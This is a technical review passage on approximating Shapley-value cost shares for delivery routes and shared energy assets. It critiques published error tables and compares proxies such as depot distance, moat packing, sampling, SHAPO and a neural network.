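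For the same reason, a proxy with small errors can still rank badly when the participants have similar values. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, estimated how much ten data providers contribute to a model. On one dataset, permutation sampling had a mean percentage error of 3.9 per cent and inverted an average of 1.8 of the 45 pairs. On another, its error was slightly lower, at 3.5 per cent, but it inverted 6.6 pairs. (Their formula counts each inverted pair twice, so these figures are half of those they print.)

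If the company will renegotiate with only one customer, it needs to know how often the proxy ranks the most expensive customer first. If someone will look at a shortlist, it is enough to know how often that customer is in the proxy's top three. Both rates need to be compared with chance. A random ranking of twenty stops puts the most expensive one first 5 per cent of the time and in the top three 15 per cent of the time. For ten stops, the figures are 10 and 30 per cent. Neither rate reflects how large a miss is. P ranks B first instead of A, but B's Shapley value is only \$40 lower, so the company would still be talking to one of its most expensive customers.

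### What normalising hides

Aziz and colleagues divide every allocation by its sum before scoring it, so that the shares add up to 1. This lets them compare proxies whose charges don't add up to the cost of the route, and it leaves the ranking of the charges unchanged as long as their sum is positive.

Normalising hides error in the total. A proxy that overstated every charge by 30 per cent would get a perfect score, which would mislead a company that wanted to quote a price before planning the route. Normalising also spreads one customer's error over everyone else. In the square, the shared-distance approximation overcharges only the far stop, by 17 per cent. After normalising, it overcharges the far stop by about 10 per cent and undercharges each near stop by about 6 per cent.

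Shares also leave out the size of the bill. An error of 0.05 is \$10 on a \$200 route and \$100 on a \$2,000 route, but both count equally in an average over routes. As with Vedzhhi's spanning tree charges, errors in shares can also get smaller as routes get longer merely because the shares themselves get smaller.

### Reading the 2016 tables

The tables in the study by Aziz and colleagues are still the most detailed comparison of the simpler proxies, but several of their numbers can't be accepted as reported.

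The root mean squared error on any route is at most the maximum absolute error, because an average of squares cannot exceed the largest square. The same holds when both measures are averaged over routes. Yet the printed root mean squared error exceeds the maximum absolute error for every proxy on every set of maps. For the blend of depot distance and moat packing on maps with 20 stops, the root mean squared error is 0.0733 and the maximum absolute error is 0.0417. In the tables of Levinger and colleagues, the root mean squared error never exceeds the maximum absolute error.

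A missing division by the number of stops, $n$, would explain this. Without the division, the root of the summed squares lies between the largest error and $\sqrt{n}$ times the largest error, and the printed figures for 10, 15 and 20 stops all fall in that range. The same omission would turn proxy P's 0.024 into 0.055, above its largest error of 0.030.

The blend's R-squared provides a separate check. It implies that the blend's mean squared error is 11.75 per cent of the variance in the Shapley shares. If the root mean squared error over all the synthetic maps were the printed 0.0745, that variance would be about $0.0745^2/0.1175 = 0.047$. Adding the square of the average share, 1/12, and multiplying by the average of twelve stops per map gives an average sum of squared shares per map of about 0.65. The largest share on a map is never smaller than this sum, so the costliest stop would bear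 at least 65 per cent of the bill on average, which isn't credible for a dozen random points. With the division restored, the figure is about 13 per cent.

For a given number of stops, the slip multiplies every proxy's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change which proxy scores best, but it does affect comparisons between route lengths. The printed error for depot distance falls from 0.099 with 10 stops to 0.089 with 20, and Aziz and colleagues conclude that the proxies get more accurate on longer routes. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives 0.031 and 0.020, an even steeper fall. But the average share halves over the same range, so the error rises from 31 to 40 per cent of the average share.

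The maximum absolute error is also easy to misread. Aziz and colleagues describe the blend's figure for all synthetic maps as an overcharge of about 4.7 per cent of the true Shapley value, but it is 4.7 per cent of the cost of the whole route. On a \$1,000 route with 20 stops, the average bill is \$50 and the blend's largest error averages \$42, or 83 per cent of an average bill. The customer with the largest error may have an above-average bill, which would make its own percentage error lower, but the tables don't give that figure.

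The blend's reported maximum error falls slightly, from 0.0441 with 10 stops to 0.0417 with 20, but as a proportion of the average bill it nearly doubles, from 44 to 83 per cent. Part of this increase would occur even if the typical error stayed the same, because the largest of twenty errors tends to be larger than the largest of ten.

Misreading tau makes the proxies look worse than they are. Aziz and colleagues take a tau of 0.6 to mean that 60 per cent of the pairs are in the right order, when it means 80 per cent. They make the same mistake when they write that most proxies order about half of the pairs correctly on real routes, since a random ranking would do as well.

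They also report how often tau was statistically significant, meaning that a random ranking would agree so strongly with the Shapley ranking, or disagree so strongly, less than 5 per cent of the time. With 10 stops, there are 45 pairs and at least 34 must be in the right order, so tau must be at least $23/45 = 0.511$. The next lower value is $21/45 = 0.467$. For both the blend and sampling with approximate tours, the table gives 29.9 per cent of the maps as significant. Even if the ranking had been perfect on all of those maps, and tau had been 0.467 on all the others, the average would be

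$$0.299 \times 1 + 0.701 \times 0.467 = 0.63.$$

The reported averages are 0.68 for the blend and 0.72 for sampling with approximate tours. Judging from these averages and their standard deviations, about nine maps in ten should have been significant. That would also fit the 89 and 90 per cent reported for 15 stops. The significance rates for 10 stops are therefore probably wrong.

A significant result rules out a ranking unrelated to the true one, but doesn't show that the ranking is good enough to act on. The threshold for significance also falls as routes get longer. With 20 stops, 126 of 190 pairs in the right order are enough, or 66 per cent instead of 76. This is why the share of significant results can rise with the number of stops while tau falls.

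### Closeness and fairness

All these measures are based on the assumption that a charge is fair if it is close to the Shapley value. One objection is that the case for the Shapley value rests on its properties, and a nearby allocation may have none of them. A customer who pays more than an identical neighbour has grounds to complain, even if both charges are nearly right. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to sampled Shapley values, which can give two identical participants different amounts.

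The six-customer route comes close to such a case. Customers 3 and 4 are neighbours with almost equal Shapley values, 39.25 and 38.48, but the sampled charges are 51.54 and 27.74. Together they pay 79.28, close to the correct 77.73, so almost all of the error is in how they split their joint cost. Whichever of them joins first pays for most of the trip out to both, and a small random sample can easily put one of them first too often. Tau is still 1, and the root mean squared error would be the same if the two errors were for customers far apart.

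A small error can take an allocation out of the core just as easily. If a customer lives in the opposite direction from everyone else, as in the earlier layout with a lone stop, its Shapley value can equal the cost of a separate trip. An allocation that charges that customer one cent more is then outside the core.

Gückel and Fontaine give the usual reply for their network, that the properties fail only slightly if the errors are small. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025), which values training data for machine learning, states this formally. If every charge is within $\eta$ of the Shapley value, a participant who adds nothing pays at most $\eta$, and two interchangeable participants pay amounts differing by at most $2\eta$. By the same reasoning, if the Shapley value is in the core, a coalition of $k$ participants can be overcharged by at most $k\eta$. When the charges add up to the right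 total, the overcharge is also at most $(n-k)\eta$, because the other $n-k$ participants must underpay by whatever the coalition overpays.

This reply is convincing only if $\eta$ is small, and $\eta$ has to cover every customer on the route. With 20 stops, the blend's largest error averages 0.0417. On a \$1,000 route, a bound of that size would allow two identical customers who should each pay \$50 to receive bills of \$8 and \$92. The argument is stronger for the better proxies, but even errors of 10 per cent would allow identical customers' bills to differ by up to a fifth of the correct charge.

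In practice, the blend charges two customers at the same address the same amount. Their depot distances are equal, and they share every moat because no moat can fit between them. A rough proxy can satisfy symmetry perfectly, as an equal split of the bill always does, while a much closer one violates it. Designers can also build such properties into a proxy. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reduces computation by omitting part of the Shapley sum, and proves that the result still satisfies symmetry and the dummy property exactly.

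### Testing the properties directly

Since neither closeness nor symmetry implies the other, it makes sense to test the properties as well as the errors. For a delivery proxy, this mostly means changing a route and recalculating the charges:

| Property | Change to the route | What the Shapley value does |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Add a second customer at an existing address | Charges the two the same |
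| Symmetry | Rotate or mirror the map | Leaves every charge unchanged |
| Dummy | Add a customer at the depot | Charges that customer nothing |
| Additivity | Add a \$50 parking fee at one stop | Raises that stop's charge by \$50 and no other |
| Monotonicity | Lengthen every road to one stop | Never lowers that stop's charge |

None of these tests requires a reference value, so a company can run them on routes of any length.

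Zhou and colleagues ran such tests on estimators. To test symmetry, they duplicated each of 50 training examples and counted the pairs whose estimates differed by more than a tolerance. The tolerance was a percentage of the true value plus a small fixed amount, because a percentage alone is too strict when the true value is tiny. A company could accept a gap of 5 per cent plus \$2, for example. Their own estimator, which takes more samples for the participants whose values are least certain, broke symmetry less often than five established methods.

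Participants who add exactly nothing are rare in practice, so Zhou and colleagues checked the dummy property on those whose true share was at most 1 per cent of the total. In a test with 20 training examples, the errors in these participants' shares added up to 2 per cent of the total with permutation sampling and 64 per cent with a regression-based estimator.

If a proxy violates symmetry by charging different amounts to customers known to be interchangeable, the company can instead charge each of them the average of their charges. The total stays the same, and the root mean squared error cannot rise, because the customers' true values are equal.

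Exact duplicates won't reveal every failure, however. SHAPO charges two customers at one address the same when they are consecutive on the tour, but it charged two mirror-image stops differently in the square with a stop at its centre. A stricter test uses neighbours who are merely close. The difference between two Shapley values can be written as

$$SV_i - SV_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big(c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S \cup \{j\})\big),$$

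where the weights add up to 1. As before, moving a stop by a distance $d$ changes the length of a shortest tour by at most $2d$, so the Shapley values of two stops that far apart differ by at most $2d$.

The re-routed margin fails this test on the six-customer route. Customers 2 and 4 are 44.1 apart, so their Shapley values can differ by at most 88.2, but the rule charges them 133.17 and 0.19. At least one of these charges must be badly wrong, which we can tell without calculating any Shapley values. Passing the test does not prove that a proxy is accurate, because depot distance always passes when the triangle inequality holds.

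Testing for the core takes more work, because it involves every coalition. Since the core can be empty, a yes-or-no test is less informative than the largest factor by which any coalition is overcharged,

$$\max_{S} \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i}{c(S)},$$

where $x_i$ is the amount charged to $i$. Faigle and colleagues state their guarantee for moat packing in terms of this factor. On long routes, a company can at least check the groups most likely to leave, such as a cluster of shops or the branches of one chain. It doesn't need their shortest tour for this. If a group pays more than the length of any tour that serves it, the group is certainly being overcharged.

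As with moat packing, an allocation can be in the core and still be far from the Shapley value. Every coalition's cost can be calculated from the distances that Gückel and Fontaine print for the six-customer route. Under the re-routed margin, no coalition pays more than its own tour would cost, so the allocation is in the core, yet customer 4 pays 0.19 instead of its Shapley value of 38.48.

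## What the simulations on delivery routes found

Two studies supply most of the evidence on how well the proxies do. Aziz and colleagues compared six proxies on random maps and on real routes. Gückel and Fontaine compared a neural network with five other methods on small random maps, where they could compute the Shapley value exactly. Both studies found large errors for the re-routed margin, but which of the better proxies is most accurate depends on the kind of route.

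### Six proxies on random maps and on real routes

Each random map has a depot and 4 to 20 stops anywhere in a square with sides of 100 km, and there are 1,070 maps for each number of stops. The 119 real routes come from large delivery problems in Auckland, Canberra and Sydney. The Auckland problem, for example, had 1,166 locations, up to 25 trucks and a seven-day schedule. The locations and road distances are real, but a planning program created the routes by dividing each city's stops among the trucks. Aziz and colleagues took 71 routes with 10 stops and 48 with 20 from the program's plans.

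The table shows each proxy's maximum absolute error in cost shares, its Kendall's tau, and how often it ranked the most expensive stop first. Times are for 20 stops.

| Proxy | Time | Error, random | Error, real | Tau, random | Tau, real | Costliest first, random | Costliest first, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut distance | 10 s | 0.261 | 0.319 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 10% | 15% |
| Re-routed margin | 25 s | 0.174 | 0.305 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 70% | 63% |
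| Depot distance | up to 1 s | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 52% | 56% |
| Moat packing | up to 5 s | 0.100 | 0.191 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 61% | 59% |
| Sampling with approximate tours | 2,500 s | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 76% | 60% |
| Blend | up to 5 s | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 65% | 60% |

On random maps, sampling with approximate tours performs best on all three measures. On real routes its error triples, and it falls behind depot distance and the blend. Depot distance has the smallest error there but ranks the stops worse than every proxy except the shortcut distance. The re-routed margin has the highest tau and identifies the costliest stop most often, but its largest error averages 31 per cent of the whole bill.

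The averages for random maps cover all sizes from 4 to 20 stops, so a comparison of errors at the same size is fairer:

| Proxy | 10 stops, random | 10 stops, real | 20 stops, random | 20 stops, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut distance | 0.280 | 0.368 | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| Re-routed margin | 0.187 | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.229 |
| Depot distance | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.039 |
| Moat packing | 0.108 | 0.220 | 0.072 | 0.150 |
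| Sampling with approximate tours | 0.031 | 0.118 | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| Blend | 0.044 | 0.096 | 0.042 | 0.041 |

The small number of real routes does not explain the change of order, because at both lengths depot distance beats sampling with approximate tours by more than three times the standard error of the gap. Aziz and colleagues do not explain why the sampling does so badly. They made the road distances symmetric by using the longer direction for both, but this preserves the triangle inequality, so the 3/2 guarantee on tour lengths should still hold. The errors vary widely between routes, with a mean of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.073, so a minority of routes may account for much of the problem. Nobody outside the project can check this, because commercial agreements prevent the release of the real routes.

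The re-routed margin has a mixed record because planners put neighbouring stops on the same truck, and dropping a stop with close neighbours saves almost nothing. The rule therefore assigns most of the bill to whichever stop is far from the others. That stop is often the most expensive, so the rule often gives the largest share to the right customer, but that share is far too large. It identified the most expensive stop on 75 of the 119 routes, only slightly more than the blend and sampling with approximate tours (71 each), moat packing (70) and depot distance (67). On the ten-stop routes, moat packing did better, with 43 of 71 against 41.

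The running times also exaggerate some differences. The sampling times imply 5 milliseconds per tour, so the 21 tours required to compute the re-routed margin for 20 stops should take about a tenth of a second. Nearly all of the reported 25 seconds must be overhead in the program. Sampling with approximate tours, by contrast, is slow because the method requires building hundreds of thousands of tours.

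### Is the blend the clear winner?

Aziz and colleagues call the blend of depot distance and moat packing the "clear winner" on both sets of data. They have a good case on random maps, because the blend comes second on both error and tau but takes at most 5 seconds, while the first-place method takes 2,500.

The real-route tables do not support the verdict in favour of the blend. It does not rank first on maximum error, tau or identifying the costliest stop, with either ten or 20 stops. With ten stops its tau is 0.15, behind the re-routed margin (0.37), moat packing (0.35) and sampling with approximate tours (0.25). Depot distance has a lower maximum error at both lengths, although the gaps are small and the two could be equally accurate. The blend does best on the 20-stop routes, where it puts the costliest stop in its top three 93 per cent of the time, more often than any other proxy. Its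 figure over all 119 routes is 79 per cent, which implies only about 69 per cent with ten stops. The re-routed margin does slightly better on this measure over all routes.

The blend has an advantage on the random maps because its weights come from them and suit stops scattered evenly over a square. Adding moat packing to depot distance cuts the maximum error by 24 per cent on those maps but raises it by 13 per cent on real routes, where moat packing's own error nearly doubles.

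As evidence that the blend carries over, Aziz and colleagues write that its root mean squared error rises by only 0.01 on real routes. That is right for 20 stops. For ten stops the printed error doubles, from 0.071 to 0.144. (Both figures lack the division by the number of stops, which does not affect their ratio.)

The blend is still a defensible compromise, since no proxy beats it on both error and tau on the real routes. But a company may not need one. It could bill by depot distance and use the re-routed margin to decide which customers to look at more closely, and both rules are quick to compute.

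### Nearly equal shares and the missing baseline

Aziz and colleagues suggest that depot distance has a low error on real routes because a planner has already grouped the stops. Many of the stops are therefore equally far from the depot, and their Shapley shares cluster around 0.05 to 0.08. A rule that charges everyone about the same is then close to right, but the ranking depends on differences too small for the rule to capture. This would explain why a proxy can have both the lowest error and one of the lowest taus.

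Nearly equal shares can't be the whole explanation. On a ten-stop route the average share is 0.10, so if eight stops have shares of 0.065, the other two must account for 48 per cent of the cost. If all the shares were nearly equal, the proxies would also be poor at identifying the costliest stop. But on 20-stop routes, depot distance ranks that stop first 60 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent on random maps, and the blend does so 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent. A typical real route probably has many similar stops and one or two that stand out.

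(The comparison has to use 20 stops because the column for ten stops on random maps seems to be mislabelled. In it, the shortcut distance finds the costliest stop on 19.8 per cent of maps and has a significant tau on 1.5 per cent. A random ranking of ten stops would score 10 and about 5 per cent, whereas a random ranking of five would score 20 and 1.7. The column therefore probably describes five-stop maps, which would also account for its implausible significance rates.)

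The obvious check is to score an equal split of the bill as well. If it did as well as depot distance on the real routes, depot distance's low error would not show that distance matters. With 20 stops, an equal split charges each stop 0.05 of the total, so it is off by at most 0.03 for any stop in the reported range, less than depot distance's average largest error of 0.039. Its overall performance would depend on the outliers. Aziz and colleagues did not include this baseline, and others can't add it because the routes are confidential.

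A single map is enough to show how much the baseline can change the reading of a score. Vedzhhi prints the estimated Shapley shares of 15 customers alongside the charges under several rules, and an equal split is easy to add:

| Rule | Largest error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| Depot distance | 0.064 | 0.024 |
| Spanning tree | 0.055 | 0.028 |

Depot distance is clearly better than an equal split on the squared measure but no better on the largest error. It undercharges a customer who lives near the depot but far out of the truck's way, giving 0.056 instead of 0.120. An average largest error of 0.06 may therefore be less impressive than it seems, even on random maps. An equal split does not rank customers, so a random order is still the right comparison for tau.

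### Exact values on small maps

Gückel and Fontaine used maps small enough that they could calculate the Shapley value exactly, and they scored each method against it on 1,000 random maps of each size. The table gives mean percentage errors, and the number of nodes includes the depot. SHAPO is the proxy that keeps the order of the full tour.

| Nodes | Neural network | SHAPO | 150 sampled orders | Alternative cost avoided | Depot distance | Re-routed margin |
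|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 60.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 12.3 | 27.7 | 62.3 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 28.6 | 64.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 66.3 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 16.9 | 29.2 | 67.9 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 29.3 | 68.6 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 18.7 | 29.3 | 69.7 |
| 14 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 19.1 | 30.1 | 68.5 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 30.0 | 69.4 |
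| Average | 2.4 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 16.1 | 28.8 | 66.4 |

SHAPO beats the network only at seven nodes, and even then its errors are less evenly spread. Its worst error on a map averages 3.1 per cent, compared with 4.3 for the network, but its error exceeds 5.6 per cent for one customer in twenty, compared with 4.6 for the network. SHAPO is exact when the tour's order is also optimal for every smaller group of customers. This must happen often with six customers, so its errors are concentrated on the remaining maps. At 15 nodes, its worst error averages 20 per cent, compared with 12 for the network.

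SHAPO runs almost instantly and needs no training, so a company with short single-truck routes gives up little by choosing it. Sampling 150 orders took 118 seconds on a 15-node map and was less accurate than either method. Most of that time is due to the general-purpose solver, because the orders involve at most 2,100 tours, which would take about 10 seconds at 5 milliseconds each.

Neither study tested the blend and SHAPO on the same maps, but both tested depot distance on random maps with ten stops, so it can serve as a rough common baseline. Aziz and colleagues found that the blend's root mean squared error was 29 per cent lower than depot distance's and that sampling with approximate tours halved it. In Gückel and Fontaine's tests, SHAPO's mean percentage error was 88 per cent lower than depot distance's, and the network's was 92 per cent lower. These reductions are not strictly comparable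 because the error measures differ, but the gap is so wide that the blend is very unlikely to be competitive with SHAPO on random maps.

### Several trucks

In the tests with several trucks, each truck could carry 10 to 18 units and each customer ordered 1 to 5, so an average truck served four or five customers. These tests exclude SHAPO because it needs a single tour. The table compares the other methods on maps of the same sizes, 7 to 13 nodes. "Worst" is the largest percentage error on each map, averaged over the maps.

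| Method | One truck, mean | Several trucks, mean | Several trucks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.1% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| 150 sampled orders | 7.5% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Depot distance | 28.4% | 23.0% | 58.9% |
| Alternative cost avoided | 15.2% | 23.7% | 62.1% |
| Re-routed margin | 65.7% | 45.0% | 105.5% |

The network stays ahead of 150 sampled orders, but its lead shrinks from more than threefold to about 1.5-fold. The alternative cost avoided method has about half the error of depot distance with one truck, but slightly more error than depot distance with several trucks.

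A worked example in Gückel and Fontaine shows why marginal cost can be a poor guide to the Shapley value. Six customers order 15 units in total and a truck holds 13, so the company needs two trucks. Customer 3 is the second farthest from the depot but orders only one unit. Dropping it saves little, because the remaining 14 units still need two trucks. The re-routed margin therefore charges it 16.19, although its Shapley value is 59.39. Customer 1 is half as far away and orders four units, and dropping it lets one truck serve everybody else. The re-routed margin charges it 75.30, although its Shapley value is 45.68. The alternative cost avoided method makes smaller errors in the same directions, charging 44.81 to customer 3 and 53.52 to customer 1. The network's charges, 60.02 and 46.81, are the closest to the Shapley values.

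### A newer comparison

Gückel reported a further comparison in 2026. It tests the method that computes exact Shapley values within every small group of customers and averages them. These are the results on 200 random single-truck maps with 16 nodes:

| Method | Mean percentage error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 2 | 23.8% | 0.06 s |
| Groups of 4 | 17.8% | 2.4 s |
| Groups of 6 | 14.4% | 29 s |
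| 50 sampled orders | 15.1% | 163 s |
| 200 sampled orders | 7.6% | 356 s |
| Depot distance | 30.4% | almost none |
| Exact calculation | 0 | 1,489 s |

Groups of six are about as accurate as 50 sampled orders and take less than a fifth of the time. Their error was only 2.6 per cent at eight nodes, but a group of six leaves out just one customer there, and the error will presumably keep rising on longer routes. The comparison also omits the strongest competing methods. SHAPO and the neural network had errors of 5.6 and 3.5 per cent on similar maps with 15 nodes, so there's little reason to use the new method for a single truck.

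Grouping would naturally be used with several trucks, where SHAPO is unavailable. At 14 nodes, though, it was only slightly more accurate than sampling in about the same time: groups of six had an error of 12.3 per cent after 170 seconds, and 25 sampled orders had an error of 13.9 per cent after 168 seconds. These figures need some caution, because at ten nodes, going from 100 to 200 sampled orders cut the error from 8.5 to 4.4 per cent, while sampling theory predicts a fall to about 6.0 per cent.

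The single-truck results are more regular and reproduce the earlier ones. With 14 nodes, sampling 50 orders gave an error of 14.5 per cent in 2026 and 14.7 per cent in 2025, while using depot distance gave errors of 30.7 and 30.1 per cent.

### Changing the layout and the number of stops

A proxy can be robust if its error hardly changes from one kind of route to another, or if it keeps its rank among the alternatives. Depot distance is robust in the first sense, although its error is high. Its percentage error rises only from 26 to 30 as the maps grow from 7 to 15 nodes, and its maximum error is about the same on random and real routes. Sampling with approximate tours is much more accurate on random maps but loses most of its advantage on real ones.

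Gückel and Fontaine tested their network on a different layout of customers without retraining it. Each customer had an equal chance of falling in the left or right half of the square and was more likely to be near the middle of that half. On 100 such maps of each size, the mean error rose from 2.4 to 3.0 per cent for one truck and from 3.5 to 4.8 per cent for several trucks.

This clustering is mild. Within each half, the customers' spread in either direction is only 29 per cent smaller than if they were scattered evenly, so they are far less clustered than a street of shops with one farm on the other side of the depot. The test also covers only the network, so it cannot show whether another proxy would have done better. With several trucks, the network's 4.8 per cent is already close to the 5.2 per cent that 150 sampled orders achieved on evenly scattered maps.

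With one truck, the network, SHAPO and the 150 sampled orders all became less accurate as routes got longer. Over the last four sizes, SHAPO's error grew by about 0.54 percentage points per node, the network's by 0.28 and that of the 150 sampled orders by 0.23. If these trends continued, sampling would become more accurate than SHAPO at about 25 nodes, which is within the range of ordinary delivery routes. At 15 nodes, even the network trained only on maps with at most 12 nodes was more accurate than SHAPO, with an error of 4.5 per cent against 5.6.

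Vedzhhi tested longer routes, using 20 of the published random maps for each size up to 35 stops. The root mean squared error of depot distance was 0.030 with 10 stops, 0.018 with 20 and 0.0125 with 35, which is 30, 37 and 44 per cent of the average share. Depot distance did better than both spanning tree rules at 10 and 20 stops, and at 35 it was level with the one that builds a path. The results for 10 and 20 stops support the suspicion that Aziz and colleagues forgot to divide by the number of stops, because dividing their printed errors gives similar values, 0.031 and 0.020.

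Combining rules reduced the error on these maps. Vedzhhi trained a random forest to predict the charges from depot distance, the shortcut distance and the path rule, using maps with 10, 20 and 30 stops. On maps with 15 stops, a size not used in training, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.024 for depot distance alone. The shortcut distance is one of the inputs that the 2016 blend left out.

For maps with 31 to 35 nodes, Gückel and Fontaine could report only the correlation between the network's predictions and estimated labels, which was 0.94 for one truck and 0.97 for several. Calculating the features took 0.76 seconds per map, so speed is not an obstacle at this size.

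The correlations are weaker evidence than the percentage errors on small maps, partly because a method can have a high correlation and still make large errors. On the earlier six-customer route with a tour of 280.40, charges from the alternative cost avoided method correlate with the Shapley values at 0.993, but the method overcharges one customer by 48 per cent. A correlation of 0.94 leaves 12 per cent of the variance in the labels unexplained. If charges vary as much as on Vedzhhi's map with 15 customers, the typical gap between prediction and label is nearly a fifth of an average charge. Some of this gap comes from noise in the labels and some from the network's error, and the correlation doesn't show how much comes from each.

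Part of the agreement may also arise because the same approximate routing method produced both the labels and the marginal costs that the network uses as a feature. The method's tours were 0.6 per cent too long at 13 nodes and 1.6 per cent too long at 15, and Gückel and Fontaine give no figure for 35. They also report no correlation for depot distance on these maps, so the correlation of 0.94 has no comparison.

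A direct test would be practical on one computer. With 10,000 random orders and exact tours, the reference values for a 35-node map should be accurate to within 1 or 2 per cent on average. Each map needs at most 340,000 tours, or about an hour and a half of computing if each tour takes 15 milliseconds, so preparing 50 maps would take about three days.

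## Tests on other shared costs: energy communities, inventory routing and bin packing

The re-routed margin, which charges each participant according to the marginal cost they add to the full group, was among the worst proxies on delivery routes, with an average error of 66 per cent. *Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing* (Cremers, Robu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same rule to households that share an electricity supply, and the error was below 1 per cent in every community of more than 100 households. The difference in error must come from the cost function.

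### Households that share a wind turbine and a battery

The households in these communities own a wind turbine and a battery together and buy the rest of their electricity as a group. A coalition's cost consists of its turbine, its battery and the electricity it buys at 16 pence per kilowatt-hour. Surplus wind power charges the battery, and once the battery is full, the rest goes to the grid without payment. Cooperation saves money because households use electricity at different times, so one can use wind power that another would have given away. Finding the cost of a single coalition requires simulating the battery through all 17,520 half-hours of a year.

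Cremers and colleagues reviewed 40 studies that use the Shapley value in energy systems. Those that calculated it exactly usually had fewer than 10 participants, whereas a local transformer in Europe typically serves 50 to 200 consumers. They compared three easier methods:

- The marginal contribution method is the re-routed margin under another name. It needs one extra cost per household.
- The stratified expected value, which they introduced, replaces all the other households by identical copies of their average. It calculates what household $i$ adds to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n-1$ copies, and averages the results. The charges are then scaled to the total.
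- Adaptive sampling, a form of stratified sampling by O'Brien, El Gamal and Rajagopal, draws 1,000 random coalitions per household and favours the sizes at which marginal costs vary most.

If $a_i$ is the average of the households other than $i$, the second method's charge before scaling is

$$SEV_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(c(j \text{ copies of } a_i \text{ and } i) - c(j \text{ copies of } a_i)\big).$$

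The first two methods give the same answer every time and charge households with the same demand the same amount. Besides a household's own demand, they use only the combined demand of the others, so a member can check its unscaled charge without seeing a neighbour's meter readings.

### Exact values from a few identical types

Cremers and colleagues got a reference value for 200 households by sorting them into a few types and giving every household of a type the same demand. A coalition's cost then depends only on how many households of each type it contains.

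Take 100 households in four types of 25. A coalition can contain between 0 and 25 households of each type, so there are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ different costs to calculate, instead of one for each of the $2^{100}$ (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) coalitions. The Shapley value follows in four steps:

1. Calculate and store the cost for every combination of counts.
2. Pick a household and a place in the joining order. For every mix of households that could be ahead of it, look up what the household adds and multiply by the probability of that mix. If the household is of type 1 and joins third, for example, the two ahead of it are one of 4,851 equally likely pairs. In 276 of these, both are of type 1, and in 600, one is of type 1 and the other of type 2.
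3. Average the results over all 100 places. This is the Shapley value of every household of that type.
4. Repeat this for two more types. The fourth type pays what is left of the total, divided equally among its members.

In general, let the community have $t_k$ households of type $k$, and let $s_k$ of them be in the coalition. A household of type $k$ then pays

$$SV_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\ \sum_{s_1+\dots+s_K=j} \frac{\binom{t_k-1}{s_k}\prod_{i \neq k}\binom{t_i}{s_i}}{\binom{n-1}{j}}\,\big(c(\dots,s_k+1,\dots) - c(\dots,s_k,\dots)\big).$$

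The pseudocode in Cremers and colleagues' paper has $n$ in the denominator where it should have $n-1$, so the probabilities would add up to less than 1.

The number of different costs depends much more on the number of types than on the number of households. A community of 180 small consumers and 20 large ones has 181 × 21 = 3,801 different costs, while one of 100 households divided equally into ten types would have about 26 billion.

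### Errors by size of community

For the first test, Cremers and colleagues used demand data from 200 households in the Thames Valley, which they divided into small and large consumers. For the second, they used four daily patterns found among 5,251 London households: a peak in the evening, steady use all day, equal peaks in the morning and evening, and almost no use by day ("night owls"). The table shows some of the annual charges in communities of 200 households.

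| Household | Rest of the community | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Stratified expected value | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% small, 10% large | £245.30 | £245.71 | £245.33 | £245.50 |
| Large | the same | £674.88 | £671.19 | £674.64 | £674.47 |
| Evening peak | 70% evening peak, 10% each other type | £341.55 | £341.70 | £341.56 | £341.59 |
| Night owl | the same | £239.86 | £238.65 | £239.72 | £239.73 |
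| Night owl | 10% night owls, 30% each other type | £234.65 | £233.18 | £234.19 | £234.62 |

The largest error in the table is 0.6 per cent. Small communities are harder for the marginal contribution method, which was off by about 5 per cent for large consumers in one of them. The other two methods did well at all sizes. These are their mean percentage errors, averaged over communities of 10 to 200 households:

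| Mix of households | Stratified expected value | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% small, 10% large | 0.034% | 0.111% |
| 80% small, 20% large | 0.029% | 0.093% |
| 70% evening peak, 10% each other type | 0.007% | 0.025% |
| 30% each of three types, 10% night owls | 0.034% | 0.028% |

The stratified expected value is most accurate when most players are of one type. It uses the cost of an average coalition in place of the average cost of all coalitions of that size, and the two are nearly equal when random coalitions are similar. Coalitions vary more when the types are more evenly mixed.

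It also takes less computation than the sampling, but this advantage shrinks as the community grows. It needs $n$ marginal costs per household, while the sampling always needs 1,000. That is a tenth as many with 100 households, a fifth as many with 200, and the same number with 1,000.

### Why large communities are easy in these tests

Cremers and colleagues attribute the small errors to the smoothing effect of large numbers. But most proxies become less accurate as delivery routes get longer, so large numbers alone can't be the reason.

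The more important reason is that each coalition's turbine and battery are sized in proportion to its number of households. If a coalition doubles in size without changing its mix, its demand, wind power and storage all double, and so does its cost. The cost a household adds therefore depends on the mix of households already there and hardly at all on their number. In a random joining order, the mix settles close to that of the whole community after the first few households have joined. From then on, a household adds nearly the same cost wherever it joins, so its marginal cost to the full group is a good estimate of its average marginal cost.

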